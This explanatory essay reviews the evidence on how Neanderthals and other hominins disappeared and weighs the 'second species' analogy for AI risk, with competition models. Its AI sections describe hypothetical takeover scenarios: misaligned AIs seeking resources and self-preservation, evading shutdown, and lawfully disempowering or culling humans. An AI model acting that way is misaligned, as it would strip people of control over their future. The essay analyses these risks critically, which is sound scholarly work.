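# Did humans outcompete the other hominins, and what would that imply for advanced AI?

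## Who were the other hominins, and when did they disappear?

Modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) are the only surviving hominins, the species on the human side of the split from the chimpanzee lineage. They emerged in Africa about 300,000 years ago, and other hominins existed for most of the time since. At least five other kinds lived in Europe and Asia within the past 120,000 years. Archaeologists have argued for more than a century over whether modern humans caused the best known of these, the Neanderthals, to disappear.

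The Neanderthals are named after Germany's Neander Valley, where quarry workers dug up the bones of one in 1856. Geneticists identified the Denisovans in 2010, when DNA from a finger bone found in Siberia's Denisova Cave matched neither Neanderthals nor modern humans. Two small-bodied species lived on islands: *Homo floresiensis* on Flores in Indonesia, and *Homo luzonensis* on Luzon in the Philippines. Researchers have only a handful of teeth and bones from *Homo luzonensis*. *Homo erectus* is much older than any of these. It reached Asia well over a million years ago, and its last known population lived on Java.

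| Hominin | Where it lived | Latest secure date | Were modern humans nearby? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | Europe and western Asia, as far east as the Altai Mountains in Siberia | About 40,000 years ago | Yes; the two interbred |
| Denisovans | Siberia, the Tibetan Plateau and probably much of eastern Asia | Some time after 49,000–45,000 years ago, judging from DNA | Yes; the two interbred |
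| *Homo floresiensis* | Flores | About 60,000 years ago for bones, 50,000 for stone tools | Possibly; no proof of contact |
| *Homo luzonensis* | Luzon | More than 50,000 years ago | Possibly; no proof of contact |
| Late *Homo erectus* | Java | Between 117,000 and 108,000 years ago | Not on present evidence |

The Denisovan date is inferred from DNA inherited by modern humans. In *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024) point out that every population with Denisovan ancestry also carries Neanderthal DNA from one shared episode of interbreeding, which they date to between 49,000 and 45,000 years ago. The interbreeding with Denisovans must have happened later, so Denisovans were still alive after that episode. It is unclear how much longer they survived. A rib from the Tibetan Plateau may be younger, but it could date from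 anywhere between 48,000 and 32,000 years ago.

The evidence that our species met the island species is thinner than popular accounts suggest. *The last days of the Neanderthals* (Rodríguez-Hidalgo, 2025) lists both among the humans that our species met as it spread, but the dates show only that a meeting was possible. Modern humans were in Southeast Asia and Oceania by about 47,000 years ago, according to *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event* (Max Planck Society, 2024). That is a few thousand years after the last stone tools attributed to *Homo floresiensis*, so a modest error in either date would mean that the two species overlapped. Only the Neanderthals left enough bones, tools and DNA for a detailed argument about what happened.

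### Neanderthal life

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 until around 40,000 years ago, according to *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026). That is longer than modern humans have existed. Neanderthals survived at least ten major climate swings, spreading north and east in mild periods and retreating to southern refuges when the ice advanced.

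The Neanderthals whom modern humans met in Europe, though, were largely the descendants of one group that had expanded again after a contraction. In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) compared 59 sequences of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. They found that most late Neanderthals in Europe, from Spain to the Caucasus, belonged to a single maternal branch that began to diversify about 65,000 years ago, probably in southwestern France. Older branches had mostly vanished by then, and archaeological sites from before this expansion cover a smaller area.

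Neanderthals were stocky people with brains about the size of ours. Men were about 5 feet 4 inches tall and women about 5 feet. Blakemore's *Who were the Neanderthals* estimates that they needed up to 4,480 calories a day. They made spears, scrapers and axes, worked wood, and processed hides, probably for clothing. On the cold plains of northern Europe they lived mainly on large herbivores, and some groups depended on one or two prey animals, such as bison at Mauran in France and reindeer at Jonzac. Around the Mediterranean they ate a broader diet that included plants, birds, rabbits, turtles and seafood.

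The size of Neanderthal groups is harder to establish. Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals* puts it at fewer than 20 adults. Some of the best genetic evidence for small, closed groups comes from Chagyrskaya Cave in the Altai, where geneticists found several close relatives among 11 individuals, but the Altai is the far eastern edge of the Neanderthal range. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues studied genetic data from the western end, from 27 Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France. They found no close relatives among the remains they could test for kinship, and the best-preserved genome showed no sign of the mating between close kin known from the Altai. They conclude that these western Neanderthals lived in larger or better-connected groups. Neanderthals may have camped in small bands and still been able to meet many people outside them over a lifetime.

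### How researchers date the last Neanderthals

Most of the dates near 40,000 years come from radiocarbon dating. Plants take in carbon from the air, including a little radioactive carbon-14, and animals get it from what they eat. When they die, they stop taking in carbon, and half of the remaining carbon-14 decays every 5,730 years. The fraction left after *t* years is (1/2)^(*t*/5,730), so a laboratory can measure that fraction and solve for *t*.

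After 40,000 years a bone retains only about 0.8 percent of its original carbon-14, and beyond about 50,000 years radiocarbon dating stops working. With so little left, traces of younger carbon from soil, glue or varnish can shift the measured age by thousands of years. If modern carbon makes up 1 percent of the carbon in a sample from a 40,000-year-old bone, the laboratory measures about 1.8 percent of the original level instead of 0.8, and the bone appears to be about 33,000 years old. The same contamination in a 25,000-year-old bone would shift the result by only about 1,500 years. Contamination with recent carbon always makes old bones look younger, so it makes Neanderthals appear to have survived later than they did.

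Higham (2015) estimates in *European Middle and Upper Palaeolithic radiocarbon dates are often older than they look* that as many as 70 percent of the oldest radiocarbon dates in the literature may be too young. Earlier tests dated Neanderthals from Spy, Belgium, to as recently as about 24,000 radiocarbon years ago. A later team isolated single compounds from the bone, which removes contamination better than older treatments, and found that the earlier dates were too young by up to 10,000 years, according to the abstract reprinted by Inverse. A specimen from Goyet, also in Belgium, was dated to 37,000 to 36,000 years ago, but Fotiadou and colleagues attribute that young date to varnish contamination. Its mitochondrial DNA is identical to that of another Goyet individual directly dated to 43,000 to 42,000 years ago. The match suggests that the first specimen is older too, but doesn't prove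 it, because mitochondrial DNA can pass unchanged through many generations.

Even a perfectly clean sample would have a second problem, because the air has not always held the same amount of carbon-14. Researchers therefore use a calibration curve to convert raw measurements into calendar years. Between 48,000 and 40,000 years ago, carbon-14 production rose steeply as the Earth's magnetic field weakened, so later bones started out with more of it and now look too young compared with earlier ones. According to Djakovic, Key and Soressi (2022), in *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap between Homo sapiens and Neandertals*, two bones from this period that are a thousand calendar years apart can differ by nearly two thousand radiocarbon years. The curve in use since 2020 corrects for this, and it gives a shorter period for the change from Neanderthals to modern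 humans than researchers had assumed.

Other methods reach further back but are less precise. Luminescence dating measures how long ago grains of sediment were last exposed to light or strong heat, and electron spin resonance measures the radiation damage that has built up in tooth enamel. Such methods gave an age of 111,000 years, give or take 11,000, for a Neanderthal tooth from Pešturina in Serbia. A date with that much uncertainty can place a fossil in the right part of the ice age but can't show who was in a valley first. Geneticists can also estimate age by counting the mutations that an ancient genome lacks compared with a living person's. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues estimated this way that one Goyet Neanderthal was about 46,000 years old, but estimates from individual chromosomes varied by tens of thousands of years.

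The last Neanderthals almost certainly lived later than the youngest known fossil, however accurately it is dated, because very few bodies fossilise and archaeologists find only some of those. Djakovic and colleagues tried to estimate how much later from the spacing of the latest finds. If the finds thin out gradually, the population probably lasted well beyond the final one, but if they are close together and then stop, it probably disappeared soon after. The ten directly dated Neanderthals in their study, from France and Belgium, fit the second pattern. They estimate that Neanderthals disappeared from that region between about 40,900 and 40,500 years ago, with at most a 5 percent chance that any survived there past roughly 39,000 years ago. This estimate depends on the ten dates being right, and some of the French ones were obtained with older techniques and may be revised by newer ones.

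It also covers only one region. The Iberian Peninsula is the most likely place for Neanderthals to have survived later, and Rodríguez-Hidalgo accepts a range of 40,000 to 37,000 years ago for their disappearance as a whole. He regards the much younger dates from Zafarraya in southern Spain and from Gibraltar, between 33,000 and 28,000 years ago, as unproven. Live Science puts the end at 34,000 years ago, though the youngest site it describes dates to around 36,600 years ago. "About 40,000 years ago" is a fair summary for most of Europe, but the date is less certain for the far south and even less certain for Asia, where the record is poorer.

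### What interbreeding left behind

Modern humans and Neanderthals overlapped in Europe for thousands of years, and they had children together. People whose ancestry lies outside Africa carry Neanderthal DNA. The Max Planck Society puts it at 1 to 2 percent of the genome, and Sümer and colleagues put it at 2 to 3 percent. The figure of up to 4 percent, which is still quoted, comes from the first estimates in 2010.

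The length of the inherited pieces shows when the mixing took place. A child of a Neanderthal and a modern human has whole Neanderthal chromosomes. In each later generation, recombination, the shuffling of chromosomes when eggs and sperm form, cuts the Neanderthal stretches shorter. After *t* generations, their average length is roughly 100/*t* centimorgans. A centimorgan is a stretch of chromosome that recombination cuts about once in a hundred generations. Eighty generations after the mixing, the average is about 1.25 centimorgans. In people alive today, about 1,600 generations later, it is about 0.06, and pieces that short are hard to measure.

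Sümer and colleagues studied the genomes of people who lived about 45,000 years ago at Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia, and whose Neanderthal segments were still long. From the lengths, they estimated that the mixing had taken place 56 to 98 generations earlier, or about 1,600 to 2,800 years at 29 years to a generation. They added this to the radiocarbon age of one Ranis man, 43,400 to 46,580 years, and dated the mixing to 45,000 to 49,000 years ago. Although these people have no known living descendants, the evidence suggests that their Neanderthal DNA came from the same episode of mixing as that of living people, not a separate encounter. The segments in the two groups are in the same places, and often have the same edges, more than chance would produce.

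Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024), in *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, reached a similar result from a broader sample of 59 ancient and 275 present-day genomes. They attribute the vast majority of Neanderthal ancestry to a single extended period between 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. Sümer and colleagues also found that mixing over many generations fitted their data better than a single burst, so the two studies differ less than their date ranges suggest.

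Because people today carry Neanderthal DNA, some researchers hesitate to call the Neanderthals extinct. If a species consists of populations that can produce fertile offspring together, then arguably Neanderthals and modern humans were one species, and the Neanderthals were a regional form that newcomers from Africa reabsorbed. Rodríguez-Hidalgo suggests that the last Neanderthals may have been "diluted" among the migrants rather than dying out. Blakemore quotes three prehistorians who note that there has never been more Neanderthal DNA on Earth than now, because about eight billion people are alive.

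Other scholars reply that the physical and genetic differences were large enough for two species. Neanderthal DNA is also spread unevenly through the genomes of living people. Natural selection removed many Neanderthal variants soon after the two groups interbred, and several large regions of the genome contain none. Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Nobody disputes that the Neanderthals, who had their own anatomy and had lived across much of Eurasia for hundreds of thousands of years, disappeared as a distinct population, though some of them are among our ancestors.

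Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use this history as a precedent for what could happen to people living alongside more capable machines. In this debate, advanced AI means systems that match or exceed people at most of the tasks people rely on to gain and keep control of their world. Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would not endorse. An AI takeover would mean AI systems gaining control over the human future, either by force or by gradually accumulating power.

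## How does the argument from the Neanderthals to advanced AI run?

Writers on AI risk have compared people with Neanderthals, chimpanzees and gorillas since at least 2015. Some use the comparison to warn of extinction, and others to warn that people could lose control of their future. The argument about extinction depends on a correct account of why the Neanderthals disappeared, but the argument about control often doesn't.

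### How AI writers came to use the comparison

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom credited humanity's dominant position on Earth to its brains rather than to muscles or claws. In a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he said that a chimpanzee is, pound for pound, about twice as strong as a fit man, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends more on what people do than on what chimpanzees do. He argued that once there is a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, humanity's fate may depend on the machine in the same way.

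Later in the talk, Bostrom addressed the objection that people could simply switch off a machine that misbehaves. He replied that they may have come to depend on it too heavily, and asked where the off switch to the internet is. He added that neither the chimpanzees nor the Neanderthals had switched off humanity, though they had reasons to. People are easy to kill, but they anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligence would be much better at that.

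Bostrom's remark is about control. He didn't mention food or land, or say how the Neanderthals died out. His point would hold even if a cold spell had killed them, as long as they had also been unable to stop modern humans. It assumes that they would have wanted to stop modern humans and that our better planning prevented it. Bostrom offered no evidence for either assumption, and the interbreeding leaves open how hostile the two groups were.

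Others read the history as violent. One contributor to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) presumed that our ancestors violently suppressed the Neanderthals and wrote that a superintelligence could remove us just as unpleasantly. The contributor then doubted the parallel, arguing that intelligence grows more powerful with every connection and that a society can be smarter than any of its members. On that view, a superintelligence might gain more from connecting with people than from getting rid of them.

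Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came closer to an argument about competition in a passage that *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (AI Impacts, 2024) quotes. ("X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) Altman wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want something only one can have, such as dominance of the planet. He proposed that people and AI merge to avoid this.

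In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used gorillas instead of Neanderthals. His "gorilla problem" is the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have little say in what happens to them. The gorilla comparison is closer to the AI case in one way, since people are creating AI, whereas Neanderthals had no part in creating modern humans. But gorillas still exist, so their situation illustrates disempowerment, the loss of control over one's own future, which may or may not end in extinction.

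Richard Ngo (2020) gave the argument its usual name in *AGI safety from first principles*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle a wide range of tasks, as people can. Ngo reasoned that people control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. He argued that AIs will eventually become better than people at the tasks by which people keep that control. He concluded that if those AIs don't want to obey, humanity may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future.

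Ngo thought this "second species" argument plausible but admitted that it relied on vague concepts. He therefore broke it into four claims, and argued that without a concerted effort to prevent it there is a significant chance that all four will come true:

- People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
- Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
- Their goals will conflict with ours.
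- They will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo was most confident that people would build such AIs and least confident that the AIs would be autonomous agents with large-scale goals. He conceded that he might have relied too much on human psychology in reasoning about AI goals. He noted that people succeeded because of their relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as their intelligence, so a forecast about AI has to include its motives. None of his four claims mentions an extinct hominin. He uses human evolution as the best available example of general intelligence, but says that it is not fully analogous to AI development.

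In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) reduces the argument to the premise that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He uses this version when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. He calls it an intuition pump, a prompt meant to draw out a reaction, and says it is "very far from airtight logic". He points out that one gap in the similar comparison between AI and arriving aliens is that humans build the AI.

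Carlsmith also regrets that the picture of two species in conflict leaves out so much, including curiosity, respect and the chance to know a new kind of mind. But he doesn't think goodwill makes meeting such a mind safe. He recalls Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and spent thirteen summers among them in Alaska before one killed him and his girlfriend.

By 2026 the Neanderthals had become a popular shorthand for humans displaced by AI. *Somos los neandertales* ("We are the Neanderthals"), a 2026 column in the Chilean newspaper El Mostrador, contrasts the thousands of years over which modern humans displaced the Neanderthals with the three or four years, or perhaps a decade, that some AI developers expect. The columnist worries mainly about persuasion, and that an AI may argue so well that refusing its suggestions seems like a whim. Pinheiro (2026), in *We Are the Neanderthals*,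 similarly writes of a "quiet replacement" of human intelligence. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* instead imagines a construction crew that flattens an ant hill because it is in the way. This example illustrates competition for resources better than Bostrom's off switch does, because the crew bears the ants no ill will and only wants the land.

### Barnett and Grunewald on the Neanderthals

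A more detailed argument took place in July 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Carlsmith had posted *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). The post analyses when an AI would gain more from taking over the world than from its best peaceful option. Matthew Barnett commented that such analyses overlook the drawbacks of violence. He argued that even an AI that cared only about paperclips could sell its labour and buy an enormous number of them. A war would be wasteful and might fail, and it would give everyone else, including other AIs, a reason to fight back. Barnett also doubted that AIs would unite against people, and thought that any wars of conquest would probably be fought between mixed coalitions of people and AIs.

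Barnett allowed that AIs might be more intelligent than people and have different values, but he argued that they, like people, would usually gain more from compromise and trade than from conquest. He pointed out that the rest of humanity doesn't fully share most of his values, yet it hasn't violently disempowered him.

Erich Grunewald replied that all this had also been true of the Neanderthals. Violence against them was dangerous because they had good reason to fight back, and peaceful trade might have avoided that danger. No single person controlled all modern humans, who probably often fought among themselves. The Neanderthals still went extinct, and Grunewald thinks this was largely because of what modern humans did.

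Grunewald then drew two parallels with AI. If it proves very hard to give AI the goals we intend, AIs may compete with us for land, energy and other resources, as modern humans competed with Neanderthals. AIs may also far outnumber people and multiply faster, as modern humans were probably more numerous than Neanderthals and increasing faster. He called the analogy imperfect and inconclusive, "just one reason among several" for concern.

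His comment works best as a counterexample. If costly violence, possible gains from trade and divisions within the stronger side were enough to protect a weaker population, the Neanderthals should have survived. They didn't, so those conditions are not enough, provided that modern humans caused the extinction. The counterexample is weaker against the part of Barnett's case that relies on laws, wages and property. Neanderthals and modern humans may have exchanged things, but nobody has evidence that they shared courts or enforceable contracts.

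In his answer under Carlsmith's post, Barnett separated two claims that are easy to run together:

- **The possibility claim:** a less capable population sometimes dies out when it lives beside a more capable one.
- **The default claim:** a more capable population will generally eliminate a less capable one unless it shares that population's values.

Barnett accepted the possibility claim as clearly true and agreed that the Neanderthals support it. He suggested that our best hope of long-run survival might be to merge with AIs, as the Neanderthals perhaps merged with us. He rejected the default claim, which he believed many effective altruists held. He added that the possibility claim supports fewer concrete policies. That seems right, because a possible danger can justify research and precautions, but giving up advanced AI altogether would require something closer to the default claim.

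Barnett referred to "more intelligent" populations, but he considered the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent to be rather weak. "More capable" is the safer term, because modern humans could have had an advantage in numbers, tools or social organisation without being more intelligent as individuals.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, was not reassured by the idea of a peaceful takeover. He imagined AIs that gain power lawfully, decide that people use too many resources, reduce their rights by legitimate means and then cull them until a small population remains in something like a nature reserve. Barnett replied that he too wanted to shape the future well, but that he considered a lawful transfer of power much better than a violent one and not very bad in itself. So the two disagreed partly about values. Barnett's point about the losses war brings does little to rule out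 Cotton-Barratt's scenario, because that scenario involves no war.

### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole route from the Neanderthals to AI. A full version needs five premises:

1. Competition with modern humans ended the Neanderthals.
2. Superior ability decided that competition.
3. The case is typical of what happens when a more capable population meets a less capable one.
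4. Advanced AI would compete with us in the same way.
5. No difference between AI and a rival species breaks the inference.

These premises imply that advanced AI would generally eliminate us unless it shared our values. Premise 4 implicitly includes much of what Ngo states openly, because AIs would compete with people "in the same way" only if they had goals of their own, pursued them on a large scale and needed things that people also need.

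The Neanderthals' history doesn't support the exception for shared values, because nobody knows whether they and modern humans had similar values. Testing whether shared values protect a weaker population would require cases in which a more capable population shared the weaker one's values and left it alone.

Critics have found weak points in the premises about ability. AI Impacts lists several objections to the broader claim that intelligence explains human dominance. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't obviously dominate them, which is evidence against premise 3 because the smarter animal has not displaced the other. Calculators are better than people at arithmetic but don't dominate them, so the argument needs to specify which cognitive abilities matter. And people may owe their position more to culture, the knowledge that they pass on and store in writing and tools,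 than to individual brains. This last objection is less damaging, because a population with better culture is still more capable. It would change the comparison with AI, though, since AIs could learn from much of the same stored knowledge.

The possibility claim and the default claim need these premises to very different degrees:

| Premise | To show that AI *could* eliminate us | To show that AI *generally would* |
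|---|---|---|
| 1. Competition ended the Neanderthals | Necessary only if the Neanderthals are the example; another clear case would do | Necessary, but not enough without other cases |
| 2. Superior ability decided it | Same as for premise 1 | Same as for premise 1 |
| 3. The case is typical | Unnecessary | Essential |
| 4. AI would compete in the same way | It is enough that AI might | AI must be likely to |
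| 5. No difference breaks the inference | No difference may make elimination impossible | No difference may make elimination unlikely |

The default claim needs the most evidence for premise 3, and one extinction provides little. Suppose someone has no idea how often more capable populations eliminate less capable ones and treats every rate *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After one case of elimination, Bayes' rule changes the probability density from 1 to 2*p*. The probability that the rate is above one half rises from 50 percent to 75 percent (1 − 0.5²), but the probability that it is above nine tenths rises only from 10 percent to 19 percent (1 − 0.9²).

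Even this is too generous, because it treats the Neanderthals as a case drawn at random. Writers on AI risk chose them because they disappeared. Someone who looks for an extinction and finds one learns almost nothing about the rate except that it is above zero, which is the possibility claim.

The argument also needs all five premises to be true. A reader who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵). That is the chance that this argument is sound, not the chance that AI will eliminate us, which could happen for reasons unrelated to Neanderthals.

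Still, a possibility can be worth acting on. Ngo borrows an illustration from Russell in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within a century. People could doubt the message, and doubt that the aliens were hostile, and still agree to put great effort into preparing. Ngo cautions, though, that if the probability of catastrophe really were far below 1 percent, the arguments would probably contain some fundamental confusion, which researchers would need to clear up before they could start on making AI safer.

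### Should anyone argue about AI by analogy?

Barnett also argued in 2024 against using analogies in general to reason about AI. He collected examples that compared AI to an alien species, an octopus, an engineered virus, nuclear weapons and the Coca-Cola Company. He argued that speakers may intend such comparisons only as illustrations, but listeners come away with a detailed picture of how AI will behave, even though the comparisons establish almost nothing about real systems.

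Barnett also thought that people choose analogies for the image they evoke. For example, Ajeya Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and tear off your face as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. The chimpanzee supports the possibility claim, because it shows that an animal can turn on the people who raised it. It doesn't support the default claim, because it gives no reason to think that AI is more like a chimpanzee than like a dog. The same objection applies to the Neanderthal analogy, since a writer who wanted to reassure people could point out that dogs have lived beside a more capable species for thousands of years and flourished.

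Some evidence suggests that the choice of metaphor affects which policies people prefer. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 55 analogies for AI, describes a 2011 experiment on attitudes to crime. Participants who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend tougher law enforcement, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on measures like those used in public health. Most participants in both groups still preferred law enforcement.

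According to the same review, an analogy can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This makes sense for a lawmaker who must decide whether to regulate AI as a product or a service. It doesn't fit the Neanderthal argument, because the first two premises are claims about prehistory and the third is a claim about frequency, and any of these claims could be false.

Similar doubts appeared in the press during the alarm over AI in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who complains that the field has always described computers with misleading human terms such as "thinking" and "understanding". It also quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who says that forecasts of extinction by AI are better understood as prophecies, because each depends on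 untestable assumptions about how events will unfold. Vermeer's objection would also apply to forecasts that make no comparison with another species.

Barnett wanted people to replace analogies with specific arguments about AI itself. He also offered his own picture of the future, in which AIs develop within human society and mostly work with people, and called it a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". One commenter objected that this was no real alternative to analogy, because Barnett had given no explicit model or concrete predictions. The commenter added that calling an extrapolation "straightforward" assumes that a steady trend is more natural than an exponential one or a sudden jump, and that this assumption comes from informal reasoning that is itself full of metaphor. In the commenter's view, an open analogy at least lets readers see what the writer is comparing.

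The reply is a fair criticism of Barnett's forecast but a weaker answer to the objection. Barnett had said beforehand that his picture was not an argument, and he accepted that analogies can help explain an idea. If his forecast also rests on hidden comparisons, both it and the forecast from the Neanderthals need better support.

One can argue for AI risk without citing a rival species. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lay out such a case, though they aim to show that it is plausible rather than certain. Resources and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal, so AIs with goals may seek them. They may succeed because they are highly capable, because software is so easy to copy that their numbers could grow quickly, or because people hand power to them. Conflict over resources and influence could then be catastrophic for people. Companies might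 release such systems anyway, under pressure from competitors or because the systems appeared safe in testing. This argument includes both of Grunewald's parallels, competition for resources and rapid population growth, but doesn't depend on what happened to the Neanderthals 40,000 years ago.

Another commenter on Barnett's case proposed a compromise in which people may use analogies but should treat them as weaker evidence than models or reference classes. A model specifies how an outcome comes about, so others can change its assumptions and see what follows. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate the probability of a new one. The commenter saw no sharp line between an analogy and a reference class. A supposed reference class is closer to an analogy the more easily an opponent can answer with a different set of cases.

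By that standard the Neanderthals are only an analogy, because anyone can counter with gorillas or dogs, which have survived alongside humans. They could become stronger evidence as one case in a broad list of encounters chosen without regard to outcome. They could also help to test a model of competition, by checking whether it reproduces their disappearance from realistic assumptions about food, births and deaths.

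## How can competition for resources end a population without war?

A population can die out because its neighbours leave it too little to eat. Ecologists call it competitive exclusion when one population disappears because another uses the same limited resources more effectively, with or without violence. The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause demonstrated this in the 1930s with *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism. When he grew two species in a tube with the same food, one thrived and the other died out. But the losing species survived when he grew it with a third species that fed in a different part of the tube.

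Something similar could happen among hunters. Suppose modern humans and Neanderthals hunt the same reindeer herds. Modern humans need at least five reindeer per square kilometre to raise enough children to replace themselves, while Neanderthals need six. Once the density falls below six, more Neanderthals die than are born, but modern humans keep increasing and thinning the herds. Neither group has to attack the other, and the Neanderthals may never learn why the hunting got worse.

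### The equations for two competing populations

The standard equations for competition carry the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who pioneered the mathematics of interacting species in the 1920s. They start from a population that lives alone. If N is the number of Neanderthals, then

dN/dt = rN × N × (1 − N/KN)

dN/dt is the change in the population per year, and rN is the yearly growth rate per person when food is plentiful. KN is the carrying capacity, the largest number of Neanderthals the environment can support over the long run. A small population grows at nearly the full rate because the bracket is close to 1. Growth slows as N rises, stops when N equals KN, and turns negative above it.

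Now let C be the number of modern humans in the same region, with their own growth rate rC and carrying capacity KC. Each population uses up some of the other's resources, so the equations become

dN/dt = rN × N × (1 − (N + αC)/KN)

dC/dt = rC × C × (1 − (C + βN)/KC)

The number α measures how much one additional modern human reduces Neanderthal growth, relative to one additional Neanderthal. An α of 1 means that a modern human uses as much of the Neanderthals' resources as another Neanderthal would, and an α of 0 means that a modern human uses none of them. The number β measures the effect of one additional Neanderthal on modern human growth in the same way.

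When people in both populations eat about the same amount, α and β measure niche overlap, the degree to which the two populations depend on the same limited resources. But if Neanderthals needed more food per person, as Blakemore's calorie estimate suggests, then one Neanderthal took more food from modern humans than one modern human took from Neanderthals, so β was larger than α.

To find out who wins, imagine that modern humans already fill the region, so that C equals KC, and that only a few Neanderthals remain. The Neanderthals' growth rate per person is then about rN × (1 − αKC/KN). This is negative if αKC is greater than KN, so the last Neanderthals die out. Next, imagine that Neanderthals fill the region and a few modern humans arrive. The newcomers grow at about rC × (1 − βKN/KC), which is positive if βKN is less than KC. If both conditions hold, modern humans can enter Neanderthal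 territory and Neanderthals can't recover, so modern humans replace them whatever the starting numbers. The other combinations lead to different outcomes:

| | αKC is less than KN | αKC is greater than KN |
|---|---|---|
| **βKN is less than KC** | Both persist | Modern humans exclude Neanderthals |
| **βKN is greater than KC** | Neanderthals exclude modern humans | Whoever is established first keeps the other out |

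The growth rates rN and rC don't appear in any of these conditions. They affect how long exclusion takes, but a population doesn't win just because it breeds faster.

The outcome at the bottom right is possible only if α times β is greater than 1, which means that at least one population harms its rival more than it crowds itself. Competing for the same food rarely does that, but killing rivals or driving them off the best land could. If such fighting hurt both sides about equally, it would have favoured the Neanderthals, who were there first. In these equations, a small band of newcomers can therefore have better prospects under peaceful competition than in war.

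### How overlap changes the result

Suppose a region can support 10,000 Neanderthals (KN) or 12,000 modern humans (KC), numbers invented for illustration. With full overlap, α and β are both 1. Then αKC is 12,000, which is greater than KN, and βKN is 10,000, which is less than KC, so the Neanderthals die out and 12,000 modern humans remain.

Now suppose that the overlap is 0.7, perhaps because modern humans also fish and Neanderthals also hunt in forests that the newcomers avoid. Then αKC is only 8,400, less than KN, and both populations persist. Their final sizes are the values of N and C at which both populations stop changing:

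N = (KN − αKC)/(1 − αβ) = 1,600/0.51, or about 3,140

C = (KC − βKN)/(1 − αβ) = 5,000/0.51, or about 9,800

Together they number almost 13,000, more than either population could reach alone, because each eats some food that the other leaves.

The next table shows how many Neanderthals survive in the long run at different degrees of overlap, if the region can support 10,000 of them. In the columns from left to right, the modern humans' carrying capacity is 1 percent larger than the Neanderthals', 20 percent larger, and twice as large.

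| Overlap (α = β) | KC = 10,100 | KC = 12,000 | KC = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.3 | 7,660 | 7,030 | 4,400 |
| 0.5 | 6,600 | 5,330 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 5,750 | 3,140 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4,790 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neanderthals die out once the overlap reaches KN/KC. That threshold is 0.99 if modern humans have a 1 percent advantage, 0.83 if they have a 20 percent advantage, and 0.5 if they have a twofold one. Modern humans who were barely better at living off the land would therefore have eliminated Neanderthals who depended on exactly the same resources, but even much better hunters might have left a smaller Neanderthal population in place permanently if the overlap was low enough. Showing that competition ended the Neanderthals requires evidence about both the overlap and the size of the advantage.

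*Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* (2025) uses genetic data and simulations to estimate resource overlap in a later encounter, between Europe's hunter-gatherers and the first farmers. It puts the competition coefficient at about 0.2, because only competition that weak could reproduce the long period in which the two groups lived side by side in central Europe. The simulations also required about five times as many farmers as hunter-gatherers. If their carrying capacities differed by the same factor, αKC would equal the hunter-gatherers' carrying capacity (0.2 × 5 = 1), which is the threshold for exclusion. So a much more numerous neighbour can endanger a population even when the two share only a fifth of their resources.

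### How small an advantage is enough

Under full overlap, any lasting advantage eventually eliminates the weaker population, and the process can be too slow for anyone living through it to notice. In the example above, once 12,000 modern humans fill the region, the remaining Neanderthals' growth rate is rN × (1 − 1.2), or −0.2 times their best rate. If that best rate was half a percent a year, they shrink by 0.1 percent a year, which is a net loss of one person a year in a community of a thousand.

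If *d* is the Neanderthals' relative disadvantage per year, their ratio to modern humans after *t* years is

N/C = (starting ratio) × e^(−*dt*)

If two populations start at equal size, the disadvantaged one falls to a thousandth of the other's size when its annual disadvantage multiplied by the number of years reaches the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is about 6.9. This takes about 6,900 years at a disadvantage of 0.1 percent a year and about 690 years at 1 percent.

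Starting with a much larger population doesn't help much. If Neanderthals had begun ten times as numerous as modern humans, a disadvantage of 0.1 percent a year would still have reduced them to a thousandth of the modern human population in about 9,200 years. Djakovic and colleagues estimate that the two overlapped for only 1,400 to 2,900 years in part of western Europe. If they had begun in equal numbers, a disadvantage of between 0.24 and 0.5 percent a year would have produced the same thousandfold difference in that time.

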